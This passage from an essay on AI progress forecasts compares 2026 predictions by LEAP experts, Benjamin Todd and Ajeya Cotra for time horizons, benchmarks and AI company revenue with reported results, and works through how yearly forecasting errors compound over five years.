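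The AI Futures Project says that if METR is right, AI is speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance. METR's own staff had not expected it either, according to his *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

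The five-month lead applies to one measure at one company, whereas the earlier grades were averages over many measures. Task length seems to be far behind the forecast. In the corrected *AI 2027* model, the 80% time horizon is about three working weeks (120 hours) at the end of 2026. The rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 4 to 10 hours.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Several forecasts for 2026 resolve on 31 December. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports LEAP panelists' forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon and the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI, made a forecast for FrontierMath in August 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who built the 2020 model of transformative AI and now works at METR, published a long list of predictions around the start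 of the year. Cotra came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey.

| Measure and forecaster | Forecast for end of 2026 | Latest figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon (LEAP experts) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in May; perhaps 4 to 10 hours since | Open, probably too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (LEAP experts) | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% | Hardest tier saturated in September | Too low |
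| 50% time horizon (Cotra) | 24 hours | About 40 hours, as reported in November | Open, probably too low |
| Best ECI score (Cotra) | 169 | 167 in September | Open |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Cotra) | $110 billion | Over $100 billion for leading models in October | Open |

Because records can only rise, the forecasts of scores and time horizons can already have proved too low, but not too high.

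LEAP's three groups gave median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the time horizon. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours in May. Growth from there at METR's rate since 2023 would lead to about 11 hours by the end of December, and growth at its slower original rate would lead to almost 7. Either would be about twice the experts' forecast or more.

GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, more than double the experts' forecast for 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher. A reader pointed out that this comparison overstates the jump. When the experts made their forecasts, four leading models had each solved one of the 15 problems, three different problems in all. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than the earlier models had solved between them.

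Todd expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He doesn't say which tiers he meant, but the forecast was too low either way. The best score on the first three tiers was already 40.7% in December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has since saturated the fourth. Todd expected to wait more than four years for a score that took 13 months, about the same error as in the older mathematics forecasts.

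### Cotra's predictions

Cotra's record for 2025 was the reverse of Todd's. Her forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast about a week before OpenAI announced o3's score. She expected revenue to triple to about $17 billion, which was close to the survey's median and just as far from the outcome.

For 2026 she gave ranges as well as medians. Her median for the 50% time horizon was 24 hours, five times the record at the time, and her 80th percentile was around 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of a working week would therefore be a surprise, but she had given a result that high a reasonable chance.

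Cotra's revenue forecast of $110 billion may also prove too low. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) has OpenAI's annualised revenue passing $40 billion in August, three times the figure of a year earlier, and Anthropic's more than tripling in the first three months of 2026, from $9 billion. 80,000 Hours puts the total for leading models at over $100 billion in October. Cotra describes her forecast as roughly a fivefold rise, but it is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she starts from. A fivefold rise would give about $150 billion.

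She also listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year and five that it probably would not, and expected to get four right in each list. The first list includes organising a child's birthday party and making a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph description. The second includes organising a wedding for 100 guests and making a short film good enough for a festival. Some of these tasks would be expensive to test, so she plans to rely partly on the judgement of friends who know the models well.

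One task on the second list was to write a paper from scratch that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. That prediction has very probably failed, since one sound and important result among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would refute it. Zvi Mowshowitz also reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with a proof that a computer can check. This may not count as writing a paper from scratch, since a person took part. But the hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, so if the proof holds, it came 14 years before the 2040 deadline in LEAP's question about them.

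Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. She gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the top human expert in every field and a 0.5% chance that humans would irreversibly lose control. In November METR found that people still direct the research at Anthropic, so near-full automation doesn't seem to have happened there.

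AI Digest's second survey closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion again, and adds questions about how much AI speeds up work. AI Digest can't settle most of the survey's questions until the year is over.

### How does an error in the yearly rate grow over five years?

A forecaster who expects growth of 2.5x a year when the true rate is 4.8x will be too low after n years by a factor of

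(4.8 ÷ 2.5)^n = 1.92^n.

| Years ahead | Growth at 2.5x a year | Growth at 4.8x a year | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5x | 4.8x | 1.9x |
| 2 | 6.3x | 23x | 3.7x |
| 3 | 16x | 111x | 7.1x |
| 4 | 39x | 531x | 14x |
| 5 | 98x | 2,548x | 26x |

AI revenue was expected to grow 2.5x in 2025, but it grew 4.8x. Starting from $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, growth of 2.5x a year would bring revenue to $625 billion at the end of 2029, while 4.8x a year would bring it to $16 trillion, about a seventh of what the world now produces in a year. Revenue is very unlikely to grow that much, so a forecaster who switched to 4.8x after seeing the 2025 result could make an error just as large in the other direction.

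The 26-fold error also requires the forecaster to be wrong in the same direction every year. If each year's error were independent and equally likely to be high or low, the errors would partly cancel, and the typical error after five years would be

1.92^√5 ≈ 4.3.

Forecasts of AI in mathematics look more like the first case, because the 2021 and 2022 forecasts were too low, and so was Todd's forecast of 2025. Most other measures have too few yearly forecasts to tell.

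Errors in pace look smaller when people state them as dates than as amounts. If progress runs at 65% of the expected pace, an event forecast for five years ahead arrives after 7.7 years, less than three years late. But if effective compute was expected to grow 12x a year, it would grow about 3,200-fold in five years instead of 250,000-fold, so the forecast would be too high by a factor of 77.

One-year forecasters can also start again each January from the latest scores, as most of AI Digest's forecasters did when o3 appeared. A five-year forecast made in 2026 can't be corrected this way, and it depends more on which tasks the forecaster has in mind. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt says he had expected time horizons to be about four times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks, but now thinks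 they are about 20 times longer. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, he thinks they are two or three times shorter than on METR's. By his estimates, then, time horizons are 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on the ordinary ones, a difference equal to about two years of growth at METR's rate since 2023.
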